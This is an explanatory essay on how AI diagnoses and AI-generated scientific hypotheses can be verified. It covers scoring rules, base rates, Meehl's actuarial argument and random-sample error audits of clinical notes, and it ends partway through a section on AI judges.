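# Auditing AI-generated hypotheses and judgments: what verification procedures can certify

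## What is being checked, and what a check can show

Verifying AI output means finding out whether a given output is true, or how often outputs of that kind are true. The output may be a *judgment*, which is an answer about one case, such as a diagnosis or an estimate of a patient's risk. Or it may be a *hypothesis*, a general claim about the world that data could count against. Ways to check outputs include scoring old predictions against outcomes, asking clinicians or other AI systems for a review, running statistical tests and experiments, and putting proofs through proof-checking software. To *certify* an output, or a class of outputs, is to establish that it has a stated property under stated assumptions, either by proof or with a stated error probability. The procedures certify different properties, and mistaking one property for another causes much confusion.

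Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that AI systems now produce candidate explanations faster than laboratories, clinical trials and peer reviewers can test them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once, with formal versions for only about 42% of the main results (Eigner, Süli and Hollós 2026, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*). Medicine has the same problem with clinical notes. One vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues 2026, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*). At a minute per note, reading them all would occupy more than 400 clinicians full time.

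The first example is a judgment. In 2025 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two attempts to diagnose a 36-year-old man with abdominal pain, fever and low blood oxygen. One came from a physician, Gurpreet Dhaliwal, and the other from Dr. CaBot, an AI system that researchers at Harvard Medical School and elsewhere had built on a large language model. Caruso notes in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* that the journal had never before put an AI diagnosis beside a clinician's in this series. Both worked from the same case presentation and initial imaging, without access to each other's reasoning. According to NEJM Clinician, the editors printed the system's discussion verbatim, errors included. UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2025) records that only the physician's diagnosis was right.

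The cancer biology hypothesis comes from Kosmos, an "AI scientist" from the company Edison Scientific. Given a dataset and a research objective, the system analyses data and searches the literature for up to twelve hours, then writes up its findings (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). From data on breast cancer cells before and after irradiation, it proposed that a gene called CDO1 helps to govern the response. Cell lines in which CDO1 is more active before irradiation should then switch on a certain group of other genes more strongly afterwards. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested this on 16 cell lines and found a correlation of 0.70 between the gene's baseline activity and the strength of the response, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. Of 10,000 genes picked at random, only 39 correlated at least as strongly.

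The diagnosis concerns one man, and somebody can in principle settle it against a *reference standard*, the best available way to establish the true answer. The claim about CDO1 covers cell lines that nobody has irradiated yet, so no single observation can settle it, though a few contrary results could refute it. The boundary between these two kinds of claim is not perfectly sharp, because diagnosis normally means selecting from known explanations, whereas a researcher who first describes a new disease has to invent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* leaves open whether selecting and inventing are two activities or the ends of a scale.

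### The origin of an idea and the test of it

Dr. CaBot writes out an argument and Kosmos cites code and papers, but the neural networks underneath compute their outputs using enormous numbers of weights that nobody can translate into reasons. Philosophers call such a model *opaque*. Opacity does not by itself mean that nobody can justify the model's outputs.

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished the *context of discovery*, in which somebody arrives at an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which they lay out the support for it so that others can examine it. His illustration, which Richardson quotes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, was the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. Karl Popper drew the line more sharply. He held that how an idea occurs to a person may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to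 whether the idea is testable or justified. This was not always the common view. Bacon and Newton thought that the right method of inquiry helped to justify its results. An earlier version of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article traces the change to the 19th century, when it became usual to judge a proposition by comparing its consequences with observation.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies the distinction to neural networks. In one of his examples, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the knot's signature, from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. By measuring which inputs mattered most to the predictions, the mathematicians narrowed the search to three quantities and used them to formulate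 a conjecture. The network's opacity did no harm, because the conjecture still needed a proof, and the network's accuracy could contribute nothing to that proof.

Duede acknowledges that opacity does matter when the output is itself the basis of a high-stakes decision, as in medical diagnosis. There is time to test CDO1 by experiment, but a doctor treating sepsis may have to act on an AI diagnosis before any independent test exists. Duede thinks that past accuracy alone usually falls short of what a discipline demands as justification. A serious opposing view, associated with the psychologist Paul Meehl, is that a good record is what counts for predictions, whatever the reasoning behind them.

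*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), which disagrees with Duede, observes that discovery and justification are often intertwined. They were in the CDO1 test, because Nusrat and Nusrat used the same dataset that Kosmos had analysed. If 39 genes in 10,000 track the response at least as closely as CDO1 does, anyone who ranks all the genes by that correlation will find dozens of equally good candidates, and picking one of them requires no insight into biology. The figure of 39 in 10,000 is impressive for a gene named in advance, but it may mean little for one found by searching the same data. Kosmos also drew on literature about metabolism and stress, so it may not have picked CDO1 in this way. A tester therefore doesn't need to know the reasoning behind an idea, but does need either to know which data went into it or to test it on fresh data.

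### Claim, artefact and verdict

Every check also involves translating a claim into a form that a computer can run. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the *claim*, which is what someone asserts, from the *artefact*, which is the script, test or formal statement that the computer runs, and from the *verdict*, which is what the tool reports, such as "p < 0.05" or "proof accepted". Well-validated software makes the verdict reliable as a report on the artefact, but it does not ensure that the artefact matches the claim.

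In statistics, the verdict is often a p-value. The analyst starts with a *null hypothesis*, which states that the effect of interest is absent. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For CDO1, the null hypothesis was that the gene tracks the response no better than a random gene would, and 39 in 10,000 gives a p-value of 0.0039.

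Another Kosmos proposal shows how a check can reach a correct verdict on the wrong claim. Kosmos proposed a score, the average activity of twelve genes in a prostate tumour, to predict how soon the cancer would show signs of returning after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In data on 248 patients, Nusrat and Nusrat found that the rate of recurrence rose by a factor of 2.46 for each unit of the score (p = 0.007). The null hypothesis behind that p-value is that the score has no relation to recurrence, but a great many genes in tumours have some relation to it, if only because they reflect how fast cells are dividing. Testing whether these twelve genes are specially informative requires comparing them with other sets of twelve, and about 37% of 5,000 random sets showed an effect at least as large.

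The concordance index also made the result harder to interpret. This index is the share of patient pairs that a score ranks in the right order of recurrence, with 0.5 for guessing. The signature reached 0.613, and fewer than 2% of random sets matched it. All these calculations may be correct, but they measure different things, and "the signature predicts recurrence" does not specify which. Nusrat and Nusrat classed the result as ambiguous, which seems fair.

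Kosmos proposed the gene CDO1 as an upstream regulator, meaning that it acts on the response, but the test measured an association that a third factor could produce. The same mismatch between claim and check can occur in mathematics when someone translates a theorem into formal language and changes its meaning. Having several AI systems agree that a check was the right one does not help much because, as Eigner and colleagues point out, systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree.

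### What a pass can establish

Some checks certify a property of a single output. A reference standard, where one exists, can establish *the truth of one claim*, such as whether the patient had the disease that Dr. CaBot named. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, establishes *logical consequence*, meaning that one formal statement follows from the axioms. This is the strongest form of certification, but it works only for claims that someone can state formally and derive from axioms, which excludes claims about how CDO1 behaves.

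Most checks certify a property of a group, and the most familiar such property is *average accuracy*. Mitchener and colleagues report that scientists assessed 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements that rested on data analysis and 57.9% for those that interpreted and combined findings. The average therefore shouldn't be treated as the probability that any one statement is accurate, including "CDO1 is a regulator", which looks more like an interpretation.

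The same applies to diagnoses. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) ran Dr. CaBot on referral letters for 72 patients whose illnesses earlier doctors had failed to diagnose. Its top pick matched the working diagnosis in 35 of them, though for 46 of the 72 the working diagnosis was only a specialist team's leading suggestion. In a set of 26 cases where the letter did not already mention the diagnosis, the top pick was right in 6. The success rate for the next patient is therefore about a half or about a quarter, depending on which group the patient is assigned to. A comparison between averages has the same limit. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), an AI model outperformed two experienced physicians overall on emergency records from Beth Israel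 in Boston. That result is compatible with cases like that of the 36-year-old man, where the physician was right.

*Calibration* is a property of groups of answers, although it concerns the confidence attached to each one. A system is calibrated if claims it makes at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is a weak property by itself. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a system that gives every patient a 1% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the ill.

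A check may also certify *a bound on false acceptances*. A rule decides which outputs to accept without further review, and the check guarantees that, on average, no more than (say) 5% of the accepted outputs are false. This guarantee applies to the rule as a whole and does not identify which accepted outputs are false. It also depends on assumptions about how future cases resemble those already checked.

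### Reading a rate

Working out what a group result implies about a single member takes some arithmetic. Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. It flags 90% of the ill patients (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 90% of the healthy patients unflagged (its *specificity*).

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
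| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 patients with a flag, 90 are ill. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are true, is therefore 90/1,080, or 8.3%. The system is right about 90% of all patients and wrong about more than 90% of those it flags. What drives the result is the *base rate*, the share of people in the population who have the condition. Writing *b* for the base rate,

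positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)).

If 2,000 of the 10,000 patients were ill instead of 100, the same system would have a positive predictive value of 69%. A hospital that takes sensitivity and specificity from a published study still needs its own base rate to apply them to a patient.

High overall agreement can hide a checker's failure to detect any unsafe cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which a checker disagrees with a panel of clinicians on 10 of 100 medical notes, missing five unsafe notes and raising five false alarms. Agreement is 90% whether 50 of the notes are unsafe or only those five, but the checker's sensitivity is 90% in the first case and zero in the second.

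Tests of hypotheses fit the same table. A *Type I error* is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which corresponds to a false alarm. Researchers usually fix its probability in advance, often at 5%. *Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size is real, so it corresponds to sensitivity. When power is low, a negative result is almost no evidence against such an effect. Nusrat and Nusrat describe a third Kosmos hypothesis, about DNA repair genes, as refuted, but they had complete data on only four cell lines. Four items have 24 possible orderings, so even a perfect match or a perfect reversal has a p-value of 2/24, or about 0.08, in a standard two-sided rank test. No data from four lines could have reached the 5% threshold on that test, so "unsupported" would be a safer word than "refuted".

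Base rates matter here just as they do for patients. If 100 of 10,000 AI-generated hypotheses are true, and researchers test them all with 80% power and a 5% Type I error rate, they will report 80 true findings and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of the reported findings will be true. The p-value of 0.0039 for CDO1 therefore does not mean the hypothesis has a 0.39% chance of being false. Estimating the chance that it is false requires knowing what share of Kosmos's proposals are true, and an audit of three hypotheses is far too small to show that.

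## Scoring a record of judgments against outcomes

If an AI system has made thousands of predictions about patients, its record is far longer than the three audited hypotheses from Kosmos, and anyone with access to the outcomes can score it. Insurers have priced risks from tables of past events for centuries, and psychologists borrowed the insurers' word *actuarial* for any method that predicts from counted past outcomes. In his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or statistical formulas are better at predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole.

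Meehl practised psychotherapy and accepted that clinicians notice things that formulas miss. He argued that a clinician may reach a guess by intuition or by spotting an unusual pattern, but once the guess is definite, "we can check up on him actuarially" (quoted in Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). An *actuarial check* judges a source of predictions by how often its past predictions of the same kind came true, regardless of how it reached them. It therefore works as well for an opaque neural network as for a clinician who cannot explain a hunch.

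Meehl also considered the clinician who rejects the formula's answer because "This time I'm surer". He replied that we should look at how often the clinician's guesses succeed when he feels surer, and ignore him if that rate is below the formula's.

The same check applies to an AI system's stated confidence. Suppose a system has made 1,000 diagnoses that doctors later confirmed or refuted, and it labelled 200 of them "high confidence". If 170 of those 200 were right (85%), against 480 of the other 800 (60%), the label helps predict which diagnoses are right. If only 120 of the 200 were right, the high-confidence diagnoses were no more accurate than the rest, and doctors should disregard the label however persuasive the system's explanations are. Even 85% might not be good enough, because if a simple table of past outcomes gets 90% right on the same 200 patients, Meehl would advise using the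 table.

### Why the best prediction is an outcome rate

Meehl restricted his question to problems with a short list of possible answers, in which the clinician and the formula receive the same machine-readable data. Recht shows that under these conditions, if judges score predictions by their average performance, the best possible prediction is always a function of counts of past cases.

Let *x* stand for the data recorded about a person, such as age and test results. Let *y* be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the prediction. A *scoring rule* S(*p*, *y*) assigns a penalty to predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, so lower is better. Over N people, the average score is

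average score = (1/N) × the sum over all people of S(*p*, *y*).

Two people with the same recorded data must get the same prediction, because the forecaster has nothing else to go on. We can therefore sort people into groups by *x*. Write *n*ₓ for the number of people in a group, *q*ₓ for the fraction of them who had the event, and *p*ₓ for the prediction they all receive. A fraction *q*ₓ of the group contributes S(*p*ₓ, 1) and the rest contribute S(*p*ₓ, 0), so

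average score = the sum over all groups of (*n*ₓ/N) × [*q*ₓ S(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) S(*p*ₓ, 0)].

Each bracket contains only one group's prediction, so a forecaster can minimise the brackets one at a time. The only fact about the group's members that appears in its bracket is their outcome rate, *q*ₓ, so for a given scoring rule the best prediction depends only on that rate.

The *Brier score*, a common choice, is the squared distance between prediction and outcome, (*p* − *y*)². Take a group in which 70% of patients have the event, so *q* = 0.7. The average penalties for two predictions are:

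- for *p* = 0.7: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- for *p* = 1.0: 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0 + 0.30 = 0.30

A prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25, so in this group claiming certainty scores worse than claiming to have no idea. In general, the bracket equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when the prediction *p* equals the outcome rate *q*. The second is the penalty that remains even for the best forecaster, and it shrinks only if new data split the group into people at higher and lower risk.

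A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever the true rate *q*, no prediction has a better expected score than *q* itself, and *strictly proper* if every other prediction has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. The plain distance between *p* and *y* is not proper. In the group above, the average distance is 0.42 for a prediction of 0.7 but 0.30 for a prediction of 1.0, so a forecaster scores better by exaggerating. Marking answers only as right or wrong ignores confidence, so a correct answer at 55% gets the same score as one at 99%. Checking an AI system's confidence requires a proper rule.

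The derivation uses *q*ₓ, which nobody knows until the outcomes are in, so in practice forecasters estimate it from earlier cases. The estimate is good only if there are enough earlier cases and new patients resemble the old ones.

### The evidence on clinicians and formulas

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, type of offence and work history, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the points. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. Burgess then compared the totals with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists.

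Meehl's figures for that comparison, as reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, do not match Recht's.

| Source of the prediction | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist A | 85% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist B | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points, in Meehl's account | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's points, in Recht's account | 86% | 51% |

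A different cut-off may explain the gap. Recht's figures count a man as a likely success if he had at least ten points. With a lower cut-off, more of the men Burgess expected to succeed would have failed, and those he still expected to fail would have been worse risks. Meehl's figures show this pattern.

The study is weak evidence on either version. Burgess awarded points for characteristics that went with low violation rates among these same men, so he was fitting known outcomes, and Meehl called the result "postdiction". The comparison was also biased in the psychiatrists' favour, because they could class a man as doubtful and their percentages leave those men out, while Burgess's cover everyone. Burgess did not report how often they did this. An AI system that declines to answer hard cases gets the same advantage, so a success rate should be reported with the share of cases answered.

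The remedy for postdiction is to build the formula on one set of people and score it on another. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, applied Burgess's method to 1,192 men paroled in Minnesota and tabulated the results separately for an "operating group" of 597 and a "control group" of 595. A study by Theodore Sarbin, which Meehl describes, also tested a formula on new cases. A clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota students by putting their school rank and a test score into a formula derived from an earlier intake. Counsellors predicted the same grades using those two numbers, more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The clerk's predictions correlated with the grades at 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, and the counsellors' at 0.35 and 0.69. The differences were not statistically significant, but the additional information had not made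 the counsellors' predictions more accurate than the clerk's.

Another study in Meehl's book suggests that the difficulty lies in combining observations rather than in making them. Skilled case readers rated several factors from initial interviews, and a crude formula that combined their ratings correlated at 0.52 with clients' later progress in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the interviews, they did no better than chance and disagreed with one another.

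By Meehl's count there were 16 to 20 relevant studies in 1954, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. He was cautious about this. Nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and he often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Later reviews had more to work with. Recht summarises two:

| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Clinician better |
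|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136 | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Grove and colleagues counted one method as better when its accuracy was higher by roughly five percentage points or more. These tallies give a small comparison as much weight as a large one, but their direction is hard to dispute. A fair summary is that formulas usually match clinicians, often beat them and seldom do worse.

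It doesn't follow that a large language model will beat clinicians. Recht writes that people now use "AI" for what they once called statistical prediction. That is fair for a model fitted to recorded patient outcomes, but Dr. CaBot's underlying language model learned mainly from text. When Dr. CaBot names a disease, it does not look up how often similar patients turned out to have it. In Meehl's scheme, it is closer to the clinician because it produces a definite guess by a process that nobody can write down, so it needs its own track record.

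Meehl warned that the top clinician in a study might be the luckiest of several equally mediocre guessers, and that it would take a longer record to find out. The same applies to picking the best AI system. If a hospital tries twenty systems on the same hundred cases and buys the one that scores highest, that system will probably do somewhat worse on the next hundred.

### Whether averages settle the contest in advance

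Recht accepts the evidence but denies that it is surprising. He calls the contest "a rigged game" because, if the judges evaluate predictions by their average score, the best predictions are averages, and a method that computes averages has an obvious advantage. He calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of metric fixes the best procedure. He adds that Meehl's conditions admit only problems already put into a form that suits a machine.

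This is right about the ideal forecaster but proves less about real contests than Recht suggests. The derivation identifies the best use of a given set of data. It does not imply that a formula estimated from a few hundred cases will beat an experienced person, who might have a good sense of the same rates. Sarbin's counsellors also had a richer *x* than the clerk, which if anything gave them an advantage, but their predictions were still no better on average.

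Recht's argument about what the metric leaves out is stronger. Counting every error equally gives a missed case of meningitis the same weight as a false alarm. One can fix this within Meehl's framework by changing the penalties. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, the best policy is to treat whenever the probability of disease is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. But a judge or a family doctor may pursue benefits that nobody has included in the penalties, and a decision that serves those benefits will look like an error in the record. Recht also points out that the people these decisions affect care more about their own outcome than about the average.

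Whether a poor record of prediction counts against someone's judgment depends on what they are claiming. A doctor who overrides a predictive formula because the patient dreads hospital is not claiming to predict better, so a poor record of prediction is no objection to her. But a doctor who overrides it because she thinks this patient will recover anyway is making a prediction. If she says her predictions are better than the formula's, it is hard to see what could support that except a count of how they turned out. The same applies to a company that sells an AI diagnostic system on the strength of its reasoning.

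### The broken leg

Meehl's best-known example is about a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. The table has no column for broken legs, so it still gives 90%, but anyone who has seen the cast will put the chance near zero.

Meehl granted that such cases exist. But clinicians also see broken legs where there are none, and each wrong override cancels the gain from a right one. On a yes-or-no question, overriding the formula means giving the opposite answer, so the override is right only when the formula is wrong. Suppose the formula is right 80% of the time, and a clinician with a real talent for spotting its errors overrides it in 100 cases. The formula is wrong in 40 of them, twice its usual error rate, so she corrects 40 answers and spoils 60. Her overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases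 she picks. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a vague sense that a patient is unusual probably doesn't.

*Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences* (Meehl, 1973) restates the argument Meehl first made in a 1957 article. He thought people should obviously use their heads instead of the formula sometimes, but that it was far from clear when. On the evidence he had, the right occasions were much rarer than most clinicians supposed. In one study described in his 1954 book, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. When they knew the formula's predictions beforehand, their own tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the result was of borderline significance. Knowing the formula's predictions did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

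The most plausible way for a language model to beat a table is by picking up facts in a patient's full notes that no table has a column for. The efficient way to test whether it does is to count how often each was right in the cases where they disagree, because cases where they agree add nothing to the comparison.

### One patient and several rates

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to using group frequencies as probabilities for individuals. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, that delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which.

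Allport may be right about the delinquent, but his point doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know all the causes. In the group with *q* = 0.7, the true answer for each patient is 1 (the event happens) or 0 (it doesn't). A forecaster who says 1 for everybody scores 0.30, and one who says 0.7 scores 0.21. Knowing that the answer is 1 or 0 improves a prediction only if the forecaster also knows which it is. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued that if each patient were unique, clinicians would be no better off than statisticians, because they too choose treatments based on what happened to earlier patients.

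These replies defend acting on the group's rate, but they do not show that the rate is a fact about the individual. Meehl, who was impatient with colleagues who said "we are dealing with this individual case", conceded in 1973 that applying frequencies to individuals still raised hard and unsolved philosophical problems. A retrospective on his work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), concludes that no one had significantly improved on his defence of the practice in half a century.

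One of those problems is the choice of *reference class*, the group of past cases whose outcome rate the forecaster applies to the new one. Every patient belongs to many groups. Suppose that a hospital has records of 400 patients, 100 of each of the following kinds, and that these numbers turned out to have a certain disease:

| | Fever | No fever | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
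| Younger | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| All ages | 140 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 180 of 400 |

An older patient arrives without a fever. A system that uses only age gives her a 60% chance of having the disease, one that uses only temperature gives her 20%, and one that uses both gives her 30%. All three are perfectly calibrated on these records, so good calibration cannot establish which probability is right for her.

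The Brier score does separate the systems. Across all 400 patients it is 0.225 using age, 0.185 using fever and 0.16 using both, so there is good reason to prefer the 30% estimate to the other two. But a blood test might split the older patients without fever again, into some with a 5% risk and some with an 80% risk, and her estimate would then change again. We can use the record to rank existing systems, but not to show that any of them uses every relevant fact.

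One also cannot keep dividing the cases into smaller groups. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow 2²¹ combinations, more than two million, and he had only 1,000 men, so almost every combination would have been empty. Adding up each man's points reduced the groups to 22 possible totals, but it treated men with quite different histories as alike. Modern models involve similar compromises that are much harder to inspect.

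### Open-ended answers and cases without a record

Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, and he left them out of his comparison. Most AI diagnosis is open-ended. Dr. CaBot can name any disease, and it writes several paragraphs supporting its choice. To score it, somebody has to reduce its answer to a question with two outcomes, such as whether its top diagnosis matches the final one. This makes a record possible, but Dr. CaBot then gets no credit for a second suggestion that would have led the doctors to the right test, and no penalty for a false statement in its argument.

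The guess also has to be definite. "Consider an autoimmune cause" is compatible with so many outcomes that nobody can fairly mark it wrong, so a system that hedges this way can avoid failures without ever being useful. For a general hypothesis such as the one about CDO1, one can score only a definite prediction drawn from it, such as what will happen in a particular cell line.

Some cases have no useful record at all. If a patient has a disease that no one has described before, there is no success rate for similar patients. Recht observes that when new cases are completely unlike past ones, the clinician and the actuary are equally stuck. An auditor can instead check how often the system has been right when it proposed something rare. That is better than nothing, but such proposals are few and unlike one another, so their success rate is a poor guide to the next one. A similar problem arises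 when a developer replaces the model behind a product. The record covers the old version, and the new one may have different strengths even if its name hasn't changed.

A success rate certifies how often a source's answers were right on past cases of a stated kind, scored by a stated rule. Doctors can use it to choose between two systems before either has produced an answer, and as a starting probability for the next similar patient. They still need evidence from the patient. Even if Dr. CaBot had been right in 95 of 100 earlier cases like the 36-year-old man's, its diagnosis of him would still have been wrong, and the 95% success rate could not have shown that he was an exception.

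## Estimating an error rate from a sample of checked outputs

An actuarial check needs recorded outcomes, and most AI output has none. One vendor's software drafts a million clinical notes each week, which is too many to read, but one clinician can read 300 in about five hours. If an auditor picks those 300 at random, the sample can support a claim about all million notes, with a known chance that the claim is wrong.

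### A random-sample audit

The auditor starts by defining the population, for example every note that the software drafted at one hospital in September. The result will apply only to those notes. The auditor also has to define an error specifically enough for two reviewers to apply the definition in the same way, such as "the note gives a drug, dose, allergy or diagnosis that conflicts with the recording of the visit". With a vaguer definition such as "inaccurate", one reviewer will count a misspelt name and another won't. The auditor has to set the definition before anyone reads the notes, or reviewers can stretch it to get the answer they expect.

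The next step is to draw notes at random from a complete list, so that each has the same chance of selection. A sample of notes that doctors complained about will overestimate the error rate, and a sample that a vendor picked for a demonstration will underestimate it. If doctors delete the worst drafts before they are archived, even a random sample from the archive will miss them.

Reviewers should judge the notes without seeing the software's confidence or each other's answers. Mixing in some notes written by doctors helps keep reviewers from judging the software's notes more leniently or more harshly. Two reviewers can judge each note, with a third to settle disagreements. The arithmetic below assumes the reviewers' final answer is correct, though for some diagnoses no reviewer can be sure.

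If the reviewers find errors in 12 of 300 notes, the estimated error rate *p* is 4%. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.04 × 0.96/300) = 1.1 percentage points.

A rough 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 1.8% to 6.2%. This approximation is inaccurate when errors are few, and an exact calculation gives about 2% to 7%. The 95% refers to the procedure, meaning that if many auditors each drew their own sample of 300 notes, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The formula does not depend on the size of the population, so a sample of 300 gives about the same precision for a million notes as for ten thousand. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many notes.

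### When the sample contains no errors

If the reviewers find no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero. That is absurd, because 300 clean notes cannot prove that the other 999,700 are clean. A better approach is to ask how high the error rate could be before a clean sample became surprising. If the true rate is *p*, each note is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

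upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Outputs checked, all clean | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 clean notes, or 50 hours of reading.

A single error in 300 notes raises the bound to about 1.6%. An auditor who wants to allow for one error and still claim 1% needs 473 notes, and has to choose that sample size before starting. Extending a 300-note sample whenever it fails gives the software more than one chance to pass, which raises the probability of passing bad software above 5%.

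Even with an error bound of 1%, this vendor could produce up to 10,000 bad notes a week. The bound also covers only the errors that reviewers notice. If reviewers catch half of all errors and find none in 300 notes, the upper bound is 1% for errors they would notice and 2% for all errors.

### Small groups

A low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose 5% of the notes come from visits with an interpreter. If the software makes errors in 20% of those notes and in none of the others, its overall error rate is 1%. A random sample of 300 notes will include about 15 from interpreted visits, and even if all 15 are free of errors, the auditor can conclude only that the error rate in that group is at most 18%. The auditor would need to draw about 6,000 notes at random to get 300 from interpreted visits.

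If the hospital records which visits had an interpreter, the auditor can avoid this extra work by drawing 300 notes directly from that list. This isn't possible when only the check itself reveals who belongs to the group, as with a rare disease that takes a definitive test to find. Either way, each additional group needs its own labels. Bounding the error rate at 1% in each of ten groups takes about 3,000 notes with no errors. If the auditor wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold at once, each has to hold with 99.5% confidence, and the total rises to about 5,300.

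### Checking more where errors are likelier

Auditors can get more from the same number of checks by using what they already know about the outputs. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the population into groups called strata, sample each one separately and weight its error rate by its share of the population. Take 10,000 notes, of which 9,000 are routine with an error rate of 1% and 1,000 are complex with an error rate of 20%. The overall rate is 2.9%. The precision of the estimate depends on how the auditor divides 400 checks:

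| Method | Routine notes checked | Complex notes checked | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 360 | about 40 | 0.84 points |
| Proportional allocation | 360 | 40 | 0.79 points |
| Neyman allocation | 276 | 124 | 0.65 points |

Proportional allocation keeps the number of complex notes in the sample from varying by chance. Neyman allocation gives each stratum checks in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the errors within it. Errors vary little among routine notes, so those notes need fewer checks than proportional allocation would give them. A simple random sample would need about 670 notes to be as precise. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes Neyman allocation as the one that minimizes variance when the auditor knows the standard deviations. In practice the auditor doesn't know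 them, because they depend on the error rates that the audit is meant to find, but a small pilot sample can provide rough estimates.

Auditors can also give outputs different probabilities of selection. Suppose a keyword search flags 500 of the 10,000 notes as suspicious, and the auditor checks 250 of those and 250 of the other 9,500. The auditor finds 50 errors among the suspicious notes and 2 among the others. The raw rate of 52 in 500, or 10.4%, is far too high because suspicious notes make up half the sample but only 5% of all notes. The auditor corrects for this by weighting each error by the inverse of its note's probability of selection, which is 2 for a suspicious note and 38 for any other. The estimate is then 50 × 2 + 2 × 38 = 176 errors in the 10,000 notes, or 1.8%.

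The weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate depend heavily on a few notes. Two notes account for 43% of the estimated errors, and one more like them would raise the rate to 2.1%. The method also requires every output to have some chance of selection. If an auditor never checks the AI system's high-confidence outputs, the audit will miss any errors among them.

In *active testing*, the auditor chooses new cases using the labels so far and a second model that predicts which labels will be most informative, then reweights the results. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applied this to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on four text-classification tasks and got accurate estimates from few labels. Its approximate 95% intervals for the error in an estimate contained the true error 88% of the time. That is good enough for a rough diagnostic, which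 is what the paper offers, but not for an auditor who promises 95% coverage.

### Adding an AI system's labels

An *AI judge*, a model that grades another system's output, can label every note cheaply, but nobody knows beforehand how biased its labels are. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human-labelled sample to measure the bias and remove it. Let *f* be the judge's label for a note (1 for an error, 0 for none) and *y* the human label. Then

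estimated error rate = (mean of *f* over the notes with only AI labels) + (mean of *y* − *f* over the notes with both labels).

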